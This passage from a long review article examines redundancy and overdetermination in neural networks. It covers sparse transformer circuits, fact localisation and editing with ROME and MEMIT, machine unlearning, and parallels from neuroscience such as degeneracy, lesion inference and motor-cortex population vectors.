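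Size doesn't always make a mechanism more diffuse, either. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The models learned the rule within the first 2% of training, using a diffuse set of neurons. That set then tended to shrink while performance stayed about the same. By the end, 18 neurons and one attention head carried the main signal in the 1-billion model. The set didn't shrink steadily, as the number of neurons needed for half the effect fell from 42 to 21 and then rose to 41. Still, a model's redundancy evidently depends on how long it has trained as well as on its size.

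*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, a 2025 study of image models, concludes that larger models have more redundant heads. It switched off 31% of the heads in a small version of CLIP, which matches images with text, and 40% in a much larger one. But it describes these heads as detrimental, and a model doing better without harmful heads does not show that it has more helpful heads than it needs.

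### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the most direct attempt to train redundancy away. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so representing one concept with several neurons uses up scarce connections.

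They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target accuracy while every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one whose weights are mostly non-zero) that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another encodes whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

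Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, models with fewer connections had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the models wider led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

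Some redundancy remained even after this. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same place. Gao and colleagues deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first to compensate. This simplifies the explanation but merges two contributors into one coarse variable.

The circuits may also be too small. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces the main result on two of three language tasks, with a weaker effect on the third, but also shows that the search can find circuits for nonsensical tasks. For the task of following male names with "is" and female names with "when", it found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The final rescaling is part of the problem. If the search keeps 20 of 200 equal contributors, their total falls to a tenth, but removing everything else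 also shrinks *ρ*, which can restore the model's confidence. Holding *ρ* at its original values produced much larger circuits. The dense models' circuits came from the same search, so sparse models may still have smaller circuits, but the absolute sizes are doubtful.

A compact solution in one network doesn't show that another network uses it, but Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that these findings carry over to ordinary models. Their bracket circuit averages a signal over the text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and the same happened in dense models of similar ability. They also trained *bridges*, which translate activity between a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed a sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on a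 different task, had a weaker effect. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which is not true of dense models.

Starting from an ordinary trained model takes less compute. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo extra training that penalised attention links between tokens. The models kept only 0.22% and 0.44% of these links and predicted almost as well as before. Circuits then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues infer that much of the original attention was redundant, but the discarded links may well have contributed to the original answers, because the models kept learning as they lost links,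 as Voita and colleagues' translation model did while losing heads.

### An experiment to separate the sources

To find out where redundancy comes from, an experimenter would have to train networks that differ in only one factor at a time and compare them at equal predictive loss. They would run on each network the removal test for single outputs described earlier, first with later components frozen and then with them free to respond, and record what fraction of an answer's support can be removed before the answer changes.

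| Possible source | What to change | Expected result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | The dropout rate, at fixed width | The removable fraction rises with the rate |
| Spare capacity | The width, with the same tasks | It rises with width, and falls again when extra tasks fill the network |
| Scale itself | The width and the number of tasks together | It rises although capacity per task stays the same |
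| Overlapping cues | How often two cues occur together in the training text | It falls when the cues occur separately |
| Reward for confidence | The loss, so that margins above a set size earn nothing | It stops growing once answers reach that margin |

Part of the first comparison is already possible, because Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, including Pythia models with different dropout rates.

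## Does finding a cause show where a fact can be removed?

If a language model outputs that the Space Needle is in Seattle because of one compact part, changing that part should remove the fact, but if many parts support the answer and none is needed, changing one shouldn't remove it. Researchers have edited thousands of facts in language models, mostly successfully. But edits also work in places where the model doesn't appear to store the fact, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of a compact cause than it seems.

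### Causal tracing, ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, which runs a model three times on one prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenter saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
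3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one internal state gets its saved value back.

A state's *indirect effect* is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus the probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run. Restoring a state is a form of denoising, so it tests sufficiency, not necessity.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the sum of their outputs to the position where the model answers.

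To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory that turns a *key*, the pattern for a subject, into a *value*, the information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the subject's key *k* over several texts and searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with

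*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, and the factor *C*⁻¹ limits the effect on other keys. On a test with 10,000 facts, this change to a single matrix produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The same paper conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit can succeed in a layer that played no part in producing the original answer, which makes a successful edit weaker evidence for a compact cause than it appears.

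A later method, MEMIT, spreads each edit over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so changes made at several layers can add up to one edit. MEMIT calculates the total change needed by layer 8, then goes through the layers in order, dividing the remaining change by the number of layers left, so that each layer contributes about a sixth of the total. After 10,000 edits to one model, it gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME. The even split was meant to keep the change to each layer small, so MEMIT's success doesn't establish that the model had stored the original facts evenly across those layers.

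### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well an edit to that layer works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. If *p* is the probability of the false answer, their measure of success was

rewrite score = (*p* after the edit − *p* before it) / (1 − *p* before it)

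A score of 1 means the edit made the false answer certain. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in these scores, the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%, and both together accounted for 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, and the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Knowing where the model stores a fact should be especially useful for erasing it, but tracing hardly helped even with the kind of edit that lowered the probability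 of the right answer.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. In the running example, suppose an experimenter adds a new component that gives 80 units to B. B now beats A by 200.5 to 200, although all 200 components that support A are still active. The new component works wherever the experimenter puts it, as long as its units reach the total. Its success doesn't show where A's support came from, or whether that support was compact.

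### One mask that reverses many edits

If edits override facts without erasing them, it should be possible to cancel an edit and restore the old answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, did this with a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights of an edited matrix and sets the rest to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits. The training rewarded the mask for making the original answer more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model.

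They then applied the mask to edits of facts it had not been trained on:

| Editing method | Model | Weights set to zero | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
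| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more probable than the new one. Without the mask, less than 2% of ROME's edits and at most 7.2% of MEMIT's met this test. For MEMIT, the mask covered only one of the edited layers, so the 4.5% for GPT-2 XL is 0.9% of all the weights MEMIT edited. ROME's edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7, so the mask didn't reverse the edits by damaging the model further.

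Holmov and colleagues also looked at how the edits worked. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer contribute about 35 times as much as usual to the answer's score. Attention in later layers then added far more support for the new answer, while the later MLPs changed little. In LLaMA-3.2, the jump at the edited layer was smaller, but attention surged in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the surge in attention in both models.

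In another experiment, they kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, which is too strong, because more than a third of the edits still worked. But most edits evidently depend on these weights, whichever fact they change.

ROME and MEMIT add support for B without removing the existing support for A, so removing the addition makes A the output again. The surge in attention complicates this account, because later layers may respond so strongly to the new signal that some of the support for A no longer affects the output. Even then, that support remains in the network.

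The results for unseen facts are good evidence of this. The same mask applies to every fact, so it cannot contain the answers for subjects that were not in its training set. The edited model must still have held those answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were in the part of the edited matrix that the mask kept, in other layers, or in both. Holmov and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that edits suppress facts than that models store several copies of them.

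Ordinary training can suppress facts too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another and could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. When the model had learned by repeating statements, the forgotten facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. In 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave the fact it had learned most recently.

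### A side effect that no single layer explains

Edits can also have unintended effects, even though the experimenter knows exactly which weights changed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then asked it about 174 unedited facts. Each question came with a document, which sometimes contradicted what the model remembered. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the document's answer to its own. Before the edits, this preference varied widely from fact to fact. Afterward, it varied much less, and the model was worse at judging which documents to believe.

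With MEMIT, the spread of these preferences on false documents fell to 0.62 of its original value. Random changes of the same size left it at 0.98. MEMIT had changed five layers, so Anand saved the five updates and applied them to the original model in different combinations:

| Updates applied | Spread, relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Any one layer | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Any four layers | 0.79 to 0.85 |
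| All five | 0.62 |

No single update was sufficient for the side effect. Leaving out any one of the five removed about half of the effect, so none was necessary for some side effect to occur, but each contributed too much for this to be the kind of overdetermination in the running example. The updates mostly work together, perhaps because MEMIT calculates each layer's change after altering the layers before it.

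Anand concludes that analyzing one layer at a time would have found nothing. That is true for adding single updates to the original model, but removing single updates from the edited model shows that all five matter. The two procedures differ here in the same way that noising and denoising do for an AND gate.

### Unlearning with many layers or few

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, such as someone's personal details, without retraining the model from scratch. This is closer to removing a cause than ROME is, because it aims to take support away from one answer rather than add support for another.

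Even so, a changed answer doesn't mean the support is gone. In the running example, removing 80 components changes the answer, but leaves A only one unit short of winning again. Removing all of A's support takes 200 removals. So if an unlearning method removes just enough support to change the answer, an overdetermined fact should be easy to bring back.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, argue on similar grounds that methods confined to a small, fixed set of weights leave knowledge behind elsewhere. Their method chooses a new set of layers for each request. It masks one layer at a time, measures how much the model's loss changes, and updates a fixed percentage of the layers, choosing those with the largest effects. In tests of up to 300 requests in a row, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the removed material was harder to recover than with other methods. The method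 also filters out repetitive requests and switches between training objectives, so wider coverage may not be the main reason for the improvement. Because it masks layers one at a time, it could also overlook layers that hold spare copies.

Other researchers report that a few parts are enough. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, borrow two tests from the neuroscience of memory. Adding a memory's trace to a network without the memory should produce it (sufficiency), and removing the trace should eliminate it (necessity). They estimate the trace in each layer from the inputs that the layer receives on the target material and on everything else:

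trace = *W* Σ₁ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁺

*W* is the layer's weight matrix, Σ₁ and Σ₂ summarise the layer's inputs on the target and on other material, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. So the trace is the part of *W* that responds mainly to the target, and unlearning subtracts some or all of it.

In Llama-3.2-1B, subtracting the trace only from the attention queries, the attention keys and the MLPs' gates worked as well as subtracting it from every type of weight. Leaving those three types out made unlearning fail. They are only a few of the weight types, but every layer has them, so they span the whole network. The method was the best at preventing word-for-word recall, but it did worse than the leading alternatives on privacy tests.

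Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, looked for where models that take both images and text store facts about particular people. They trained a model on these facts, then copied some of its weights into a copy of the model from before that training. Copying only the MLP weights restored 79% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights restored 58%. These figures add up to 137%, so the two stores overlap. Removing the MLP weights would still leave the 58% that the attention weights restore alone.

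Ko and colleagues then confined unlearning to a few MLP layers identified by tracing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers about the people to be forgotten fell from 84% to 36%, while correct answers about other people fell from 83% to 75%. Changing this small part of the network gave useful control, but the model still correctly answered more than a third of the questions about the people to be forgotten.

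A small set of neurons may also control access to facts without storing them, while the facts themselves are spread over many later components. The 2026 study *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* looks for neurons that respond to a particular person or thing, whichever attribute the prompt is about. It finds that in many cases a sparse set of these neurons is enough to recover behaviour that fits that person or thing.

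The best place to edit may also vary from fact to fact. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume this in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* and edit the layer that responds most strongly to each fact. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but it also changes the weights in a new way, so the comparison doesn't test that assumption separately.

### Facts planted in known weights

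Most of these studies cannot check whether they found the right place, because nobody knows where a model stores an ordinary fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting facts in known locations. They divided invented people into six groups and trained a model on their personal details, letting each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

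They then used several unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups, and measured how well each method's changes identified the planted weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen weight from outside the set, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in a model with 1 billion parameters, the most precise ordinary method scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the planted weights and scored 0.915.

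The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's data, and the forgotten email addresses came back least often after unlearning with the oracle. Finding the right weights therefore made removal more lasting, though for numerical details such as phone numbers, removal by the best ordinary method was equally lasting. The planted sets were also far less compact than a circuit, since 5% of such a model is tens of millions of weights, scattered at random.

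Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, found that even correctly locating a fact may not show where to remove it. They too planted facts in known sets of weights, in Qwen2.5-7B, and their localisation method identified the right set with a score of 0.981 on the same kind of scale. They then compared making the model forget by changing its own weights with doing so by training LoRA, a set of small matrices added alongside them. Intervening in the set that held the fact worked better for only 17 of 36 facts. LoRA did better for 35 of the 36, so where the fact was stored made almost no difference to which method worked better.

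Hase and colleagues similarly found that some layers were better to edit than others, whichever fact was involved. Qian and colleagues' result doesn't contradict *LACUNA*, because they scored each method by how much the model forgot, minus the damage to its other abilities, not by how long the forgetting lasted. An experimenter may be able to suppress a fact by changing any of many places in the network, but may need to find where it is stored to erase it.

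### Copies, bad maps or a different question

The weak link between finding a fact and removing it has three possible explanations. The model may store the fact redundantly, the methods for finding it may be poor, or the place that stores the fact may differ from the place that best controls the answer.

The last explanation has the best support. It fits the edits that work in almost any layer, the mask that restores old answers, and Qian and colleagues' result, which holds even though they knew where the facts were. Poor localisation is clearly also part of the problem, because the methods in *LACUNA* scored close to chance. Redundant storage is plausible, because the contributions of different components add up in factual recall and the stores that Ko and colleagues found overlap. But failed removals are weak evidence for it, since removal would also fail if a fact had one compact store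 and the experimenter changed the wrong weights.

### A test of removal

A better test would take support away without adding any to a rival answer, and would try the rest of the network as well as the suspected location. An experimenter could run it in four steps:

1. Save a model and train it a little further twice, once on text that includes a new fact and once on the same text without it. The second version supplies a baseline that is much less arbitrary than zero.
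2. Use a localisation method to choose the weights that seem to store the fact. In the version that learned it, reset those weights to their values in the version that didn't.
3. Start again and reset all the *other* weights instead.
4. After each reset, measure how much of the fact's gain in log-probability has gone, on the original wording, on paraphrases and on related questions. Then check whether the fact returns after further training on unrelated text.

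The two resets distinguish the possibilities:

| Where the model stores the fact | Loss from resetting the chosen weights | Loss from resetting all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chosen weights | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Only elsewhere, because localisation failed | Almost none | Nearly all |
| In both, as spare copies | Little | Little |
| In both, as shares that add up | Part | The rest |
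| In both, and each part needs the other | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Testing random sets of weights of the same size would show how much of each loss is general damage. To find out whether the weights that control the answer also store the fact, the experimenter could make ordinary edits of equal strength inside and outside the chosen weights. If both edits change the answer but the fact returns more easily after the outside edit, the outside weights can control the answer without storing the fact.

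## Does neuroscience support explanation at the level of populations?

Neuroscientists faced overdetermination long before researchers began ablating language models. People often keep an ability after losing a part of the brain that normally helps with it, and most single neurons can stop firing with no visible effect on behaviour. Many neuroscientists therefore explain behaviour by the activity of whole populations of neurons. Their experience gives strong reasons to damage or stimulate several parts at once, but weaker reasons to think that a variable computed from a whole population causes the behaviour.

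### Degeneracy and redundancy

*Degeneracy* is the ability of different structures to perform the same function. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand and so can still do after losing the use of one. In *redundancy*, as biologists usually define it, the structures are duplicates. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs throughout biology. In the genetic code, several different triplets of letters specify the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives an example from the neuroscientist Eve Marder's work on a rhythm in the crustacean nervous system. Two simulated circuits with completely different ion channels and synapses produce the same rhythm, and real animals also share it despite differences in their circuits.

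Unlike duplicates, which can replace each other in every situation, degenerate parts can do so only in some. For example, either hand can lift a cup, but most people can sign their name with only one. *Degeneracy* therefore describes degenerate parts as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. The 200 components of the running example are duplicates if they do the same thing on every prompt. Mueller's neurons for geographical and political terms are degenerate because they respond to different texts.

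Degeneracy is a capacity, so it doesn't tell us what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. If someone lifts a cup with the right hand, the fact that the left hand could have lifted it doesn't make the left hand a cause. Sajid and colleagues measure degeneracy by how uncertain the cause remains once we know the outcome. If we know only that the cup went up, and either hand was equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, and it falls to zero once we see which hand the person used.

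Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed an older measure in 1999, which Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, explain and test. An experimenter feeds random noise into *k* of a system's *n* components and calculates the mutual information between those components and the output, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Write *I*(*k*) for the average over all groups of *k* components. Then

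degeneracy = Σ [*I*(*k*) − (*k*/*n*) × *I*(*n*)], summed over *k* from 1 to *n*

If every component affected its own separate part of the output, *I*(*k*) would grow in proportion to *k* and the degeneracy would be zero. Degeneracy is positive when small groups affect the output more than in proportion to their size, because different groups can affect the same parts of it. The matching measure of redundancy is the sum of the information from each component alone, minus *I*(*n*).

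Neither measure avoids the problem of the baseline. Take two components joined by an OR gate, and let the noise be a fair coin toss. If the other component is off, tossing a coin for one of them determines the output, so *I*(1) is 1 bit. Tossing coins for both turns the output on three times in four, which makes *I*(2) about 0.81 bits and the degeneracy 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. But if the other component is on, as in the firing squad, noise in one component changes nothing. *I*(1) is then 0 and the degeneracy is −0.41. For an AND gate, the two results swap places. Kocaoglu and Alexander also found negative values in some simulated networks, and they say the biological meaning of these is unclear. (With only two components, the degeneracy is always half the redundancy, so the measures can come apart only in larger systems.)

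The measure is also impractical. Kocaoglu and Alexander used networks of ten on–off units. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a simulation would have to run for at least that many steps to visit them all.

### Inference from lesions

The patient known as H.M. lost almost all ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, use his case to explain inference from lesions. If damage to a region causes a deficit, the region was presumably necessary for the lost ability. Brain imaging seemed to show which regions were sufficient for a task, namely those active while a healthy person did it. Researchers hoped that the two methods together would identify the necessary and sufficient regions for each task.

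Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain how brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage can each mislead when two systems are each sufficient for a task. A scan of a healthy person may show both systems active without showing that one alone would have been enough. A patient who has lost one system may perform normally, so that system seems not to matter. They propose alternating between the two methods. For example, a researcher could scan a patient who can still do the task despite the damage, note which regions are active, and then look for patients who have lost those regions as well.

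*Modules and brain mapping* (2011) describes three patients with damage to one or both of two pathways, one through the left parietal cortex and the other through the left putamen and insula. The two patients with damage to only one pathway could read, while the third, with damage to both, read poorly. In an earlier study of healthy people reading aloud, those with more activity in the left putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex, as we would expect if people can rely on either pathway. The patients alone are weak evidence, since the third also had more damage overall.

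The same review treats the two arrangements as different rules for combining probabilities. Suppose lesions damage each of two regions in 10% of patients, independently. If a task needs both regions, the proportion of patients with a deficit is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

If either region is enough, it is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

In the second case, 10% of patients with damage to the first region have the deficit, compared with none of the others. A large study would therefore find that damage to this region predicts the deficit, although the region is not necessary in an otherwise healthy brain. The problem is worse with real lesions because they are not independent. A stroke often damages neighbouring regions together, so two regions that can replace each other may look like one necessary region.

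*Modules and brain mapping* concludes that if many combinations of regions can support a process, there may be no necessary region for it, and so no "necessary and sufficient brain area". Genon and colleagues describe the field as going through a kind of mourning when it accepted this. But the conclusion doesn't establish that every function is like this, and it concerns only single regions. The third patient's reading suggests that losing both pathways is enough to impair reading, so the pair can be a cause under Halpern's modified definition even though neither pathway alone is. H.M.'s operation was also a double lesion, since it removed tissue from both sides of the brain. Degeneracy therefore supports the view that only sets are causes at least as well as it supports explanation by populations.

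The cause also depends on which kind of degeneracy is present. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) separates three cases:

- Two systems in one brain are active together, which can be simultaneous overdetermination.
- One system is active while another stays latent, as in preemption.
- Each person has only one system, but different people have different ones.

In the last case, each person's system is a but-for cause of that person's performance, so nothing is overdetermined. The system looks dispensable only when we average over people. Strategies can vary in the same way. Genon and colleagues note that someone can remember a pair of items either as one merged item or as two linked ones, and that linking is more likely to involve the hippocampus.

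### The population vector

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Each cell fired fastest for one *preferred direction* but also responded to a wide range of others, so one cell's firing rate was a poor guide to the direction of the reach. The *population vector* combines the cells by giving each one an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate from rest. The sum of these arrows points roughly in the direction of the reach.

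Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each fires at

rate = 20 + 10 × cos(direction of reach − preferred direction)

in spikes per second. For a reach 30° above rightward, the cells do the following:

| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from rest | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
| Up | 25.0 | +5.0 | 5.0 upwards |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
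| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 upwards |

The total is 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, which is an angle of 30°, a direction that no cell prefers. The cell for "left" contributes as much as the cell for "right" by firing less than usual.

If the cell for "right" stays at its resting rate, the vector turns from 30° to 49°. With 200 cells spread evenly around the circle, keeping one at rest would turn the vector by at most 0.3°. Each cell may then be a but-for cause of the exact angle, but a choice between a target on the right and one on the left is overdetermined. This is true even with four cells, because the vector still points rightwards if only one of the "right" and "left" cells stays at rest, and it loses its rightward part only if both do.

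Silencing a cell has a different effect from returning it to its resting rate. If the cell for "right" stops firing and the calculation still subtracts a resting rate of 20, the cell contributes 20 to the left. The vector then swings to 139°, so silencing one cell reverses the choice. A researcher who silences neurons could therefore disagree with one who returns them to their resting rate about whether this reach was overdetermined.

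### How many neurons can a mouse notice?

An animal may need only a small part of a large population of neurons. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) made neurons sensitive to light in the mouse barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers, and used a laser to activate chosen groups of them. The mice learned to lick for sugar water when they noticed the stimulation, first of a whole patch of cortex and later of 200 or 100 selected neurons. The researchers then aimed the laser at between 5 and 200 neurons on each trial and imaged the area to see how many responded.

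In a curve fitted to responses from 11 sessions with six mice, the chance of a lick began to rise noticeably at about 14 active neurons, 10% of the way up the curve. It was halfway up at about 22 and 90% of the way up at about 37. Near the midpoint, each additional neuron raised the chance of a lick by about five percentage points.

A small increase in the number of neurons stimulated was therefore enough to take the mice from usually missing the stimulation to usually noticing it. Above that range, their response was overdetermined. On average, a little under half of the targeted places contained a neuron that responded. If that fraction held for the largest groups, targeting 200 places activated about 90 neurons, and more than half of those could have stayed silent with little effect on the mouse's behaviour.

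The number of active target neurons also predicted licking, accounting for about 66% of the variation in trials held out from the fit, while the activation or suppression of other neurons in the surrounding network had no reliable predictive power. This suggests that something downstream responds to roughly how many of the stimulated neurons are active, even though the researchers had chosen those neurons for their sensitivity to light and not for any shared function.

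But this result doesn't show that only the number of stimulated neurons matters. A stricter test would stimulate many groups of equal size in the same mouse and compare how often it noticed each one. Single-neuron experiments give some reason to expect differences. Dalgleish and colleagues note that animals can sometimes detect strong stimulation of one neuron, but that stimulating many other neurons has no such effect, and that the neurons with the strongest effects are mainly fast-firing cells that are probably inhibitory. Most of those experiments stimulated neurons in a deeper layer of cortex, which sends the region's output elsewhere.

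The threshold also depends on the method and the training. An earlier study that used more diffuse light estimated a threshold of about 60 neurons and 300 spikes, compared with 14 neurons and about 140 spikes here. In another part of the work, mice noticed the stimulation of small groups of neurons on 17% of trials in one session and 28% in the next. They improved by a similar amount whether the researchers stimulated the same neurons or different ones, although only five mice received stimulation of different ones. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes a larger change in monkeys, whose threshold for noticing an electric current in the visual cortex fell from about 50 to 5 microamps over a few thousand trials.

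These experiments resemble denoising because they add activity and test whether it is sufficient. They don't measure how many neurons an animal could lose and still feel an ordinary touch on its whiskers. An ordinary touch activates many more cells through several pathways, and a trained mouse may have learned to use a signal it would normally ignore.

### Decoding a variable and showing that the brain uses it

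Anyone with enough recordings can calculate a population vector, even if no part of the brain responds to it. The muscles might instead respond to each cell separately, in a way that usually agrees with the vector. The vector would then predict the reach accurately without being a variable in the mechanism, much like the parasite features found in language models.

To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to change the cells' activity in two ways. The first is to change the vector and check whether the arm's movement changes with it. The second is to change the cells' activity without changing the vector, which tests whether the grouping is valid. In the four-cell example, adding five spikes per second to both the "right" and "left" cells does this, because the additions cancel. If the arm then moves differently, the vector leaves out something that affects the movement.

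Such tests are much harder than decoding. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, a 2026 review, explains that holograms can now activate a chosen group of neurons simultaneously, and that researchers could use this to compare groups if the light is strong enough for the targets and spares other neurons. In the mouse experiments, even light on the right cells affected others, and more surrounding neurons were suppressed as the number of active targets grew. Nearly half of the neurons also changed their activity when the mice licked spontaneously, and the imaging was too slow to show whether this activity caused a lick or resulted from it. Dalgleish and colleagues had to balance the trials with and without licks to separate the effects of stimulation from those of movement.

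A causal model can fit recordings well and still have the wrong parameters. Baldy, Woodman and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic causal modelling in probabilistic programming languages*, simulated three interacting populations of neurons, recorded only one, and tried to recover the ten parameters behind the signal. Different runs of the fitting method could settle on different sets of parameters that explained the data equally well, although only one set had generated the data. Finding several good explanations therefore doesn't show that a brain contains several mechanisms, and the same caution applies to rival circuits proposed for a language model.

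### Brains and artificial networks

The case for testing parts in combination, which led neuroscientists to lesion-based Shapley analysis, applies fully to artificial networks, where the tests are easier to run. A neurologist has to wait for patients with the right pairs of lesions, but GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and an experimenter could ablate every pair on the same prompt, restoring the network exactly after each test.

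An experimenter can also freeze later parts of a network, which is rarely possible in a brain. *Modules and brain mapping* describes a patient with damage to the left putamen whose left precentral cortex, a distant region, was less active than normal when reading but not when naming objects. In a network, freezing the component that corresponds to the precentral cortex would show how much of the damage's effect passed through it.

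The lesson about averages also applies to language models, with prompts in place of people, but recovery is different. A patient who reads normally months after a stroke may have relearned the skill with other parts of the brain. A language model's weights don't change during an ordinary ablation, so anything that compensates must already be present. An intact answer after an ablation is therefore better evidence of existing redundancy than an intact ability after a stroke. This advantage disappears when researchers keep training a network while pruning it, as Voita and colleagues did.

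We also can't assume that redundancy has the same causes in brains and neural networks. Animals are more likely to survive injuries and mutations if their parts can replace one another, and pooling many noisy neurons gives a steadier signal. A network trained without dropout faces neither injury nor noise of this kind, so its redundancy must have another cause. We have no reason to expect a language model to have a counterpart to the threshold of 14 neurons in a mouse.

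The population view is better supported in artificial networks than in brains for one kind of variable, the final total in the residual stream. Neuroscientists have to find out whether anything in the brain reads a population vector, whereas a transformer's designers built the part that reads this total. For a variable earlier in the computation, such as the state that contains Dallas, interpretability researchers don't know in advance whether anything reads it, so they need the same tests as neuroscientists.
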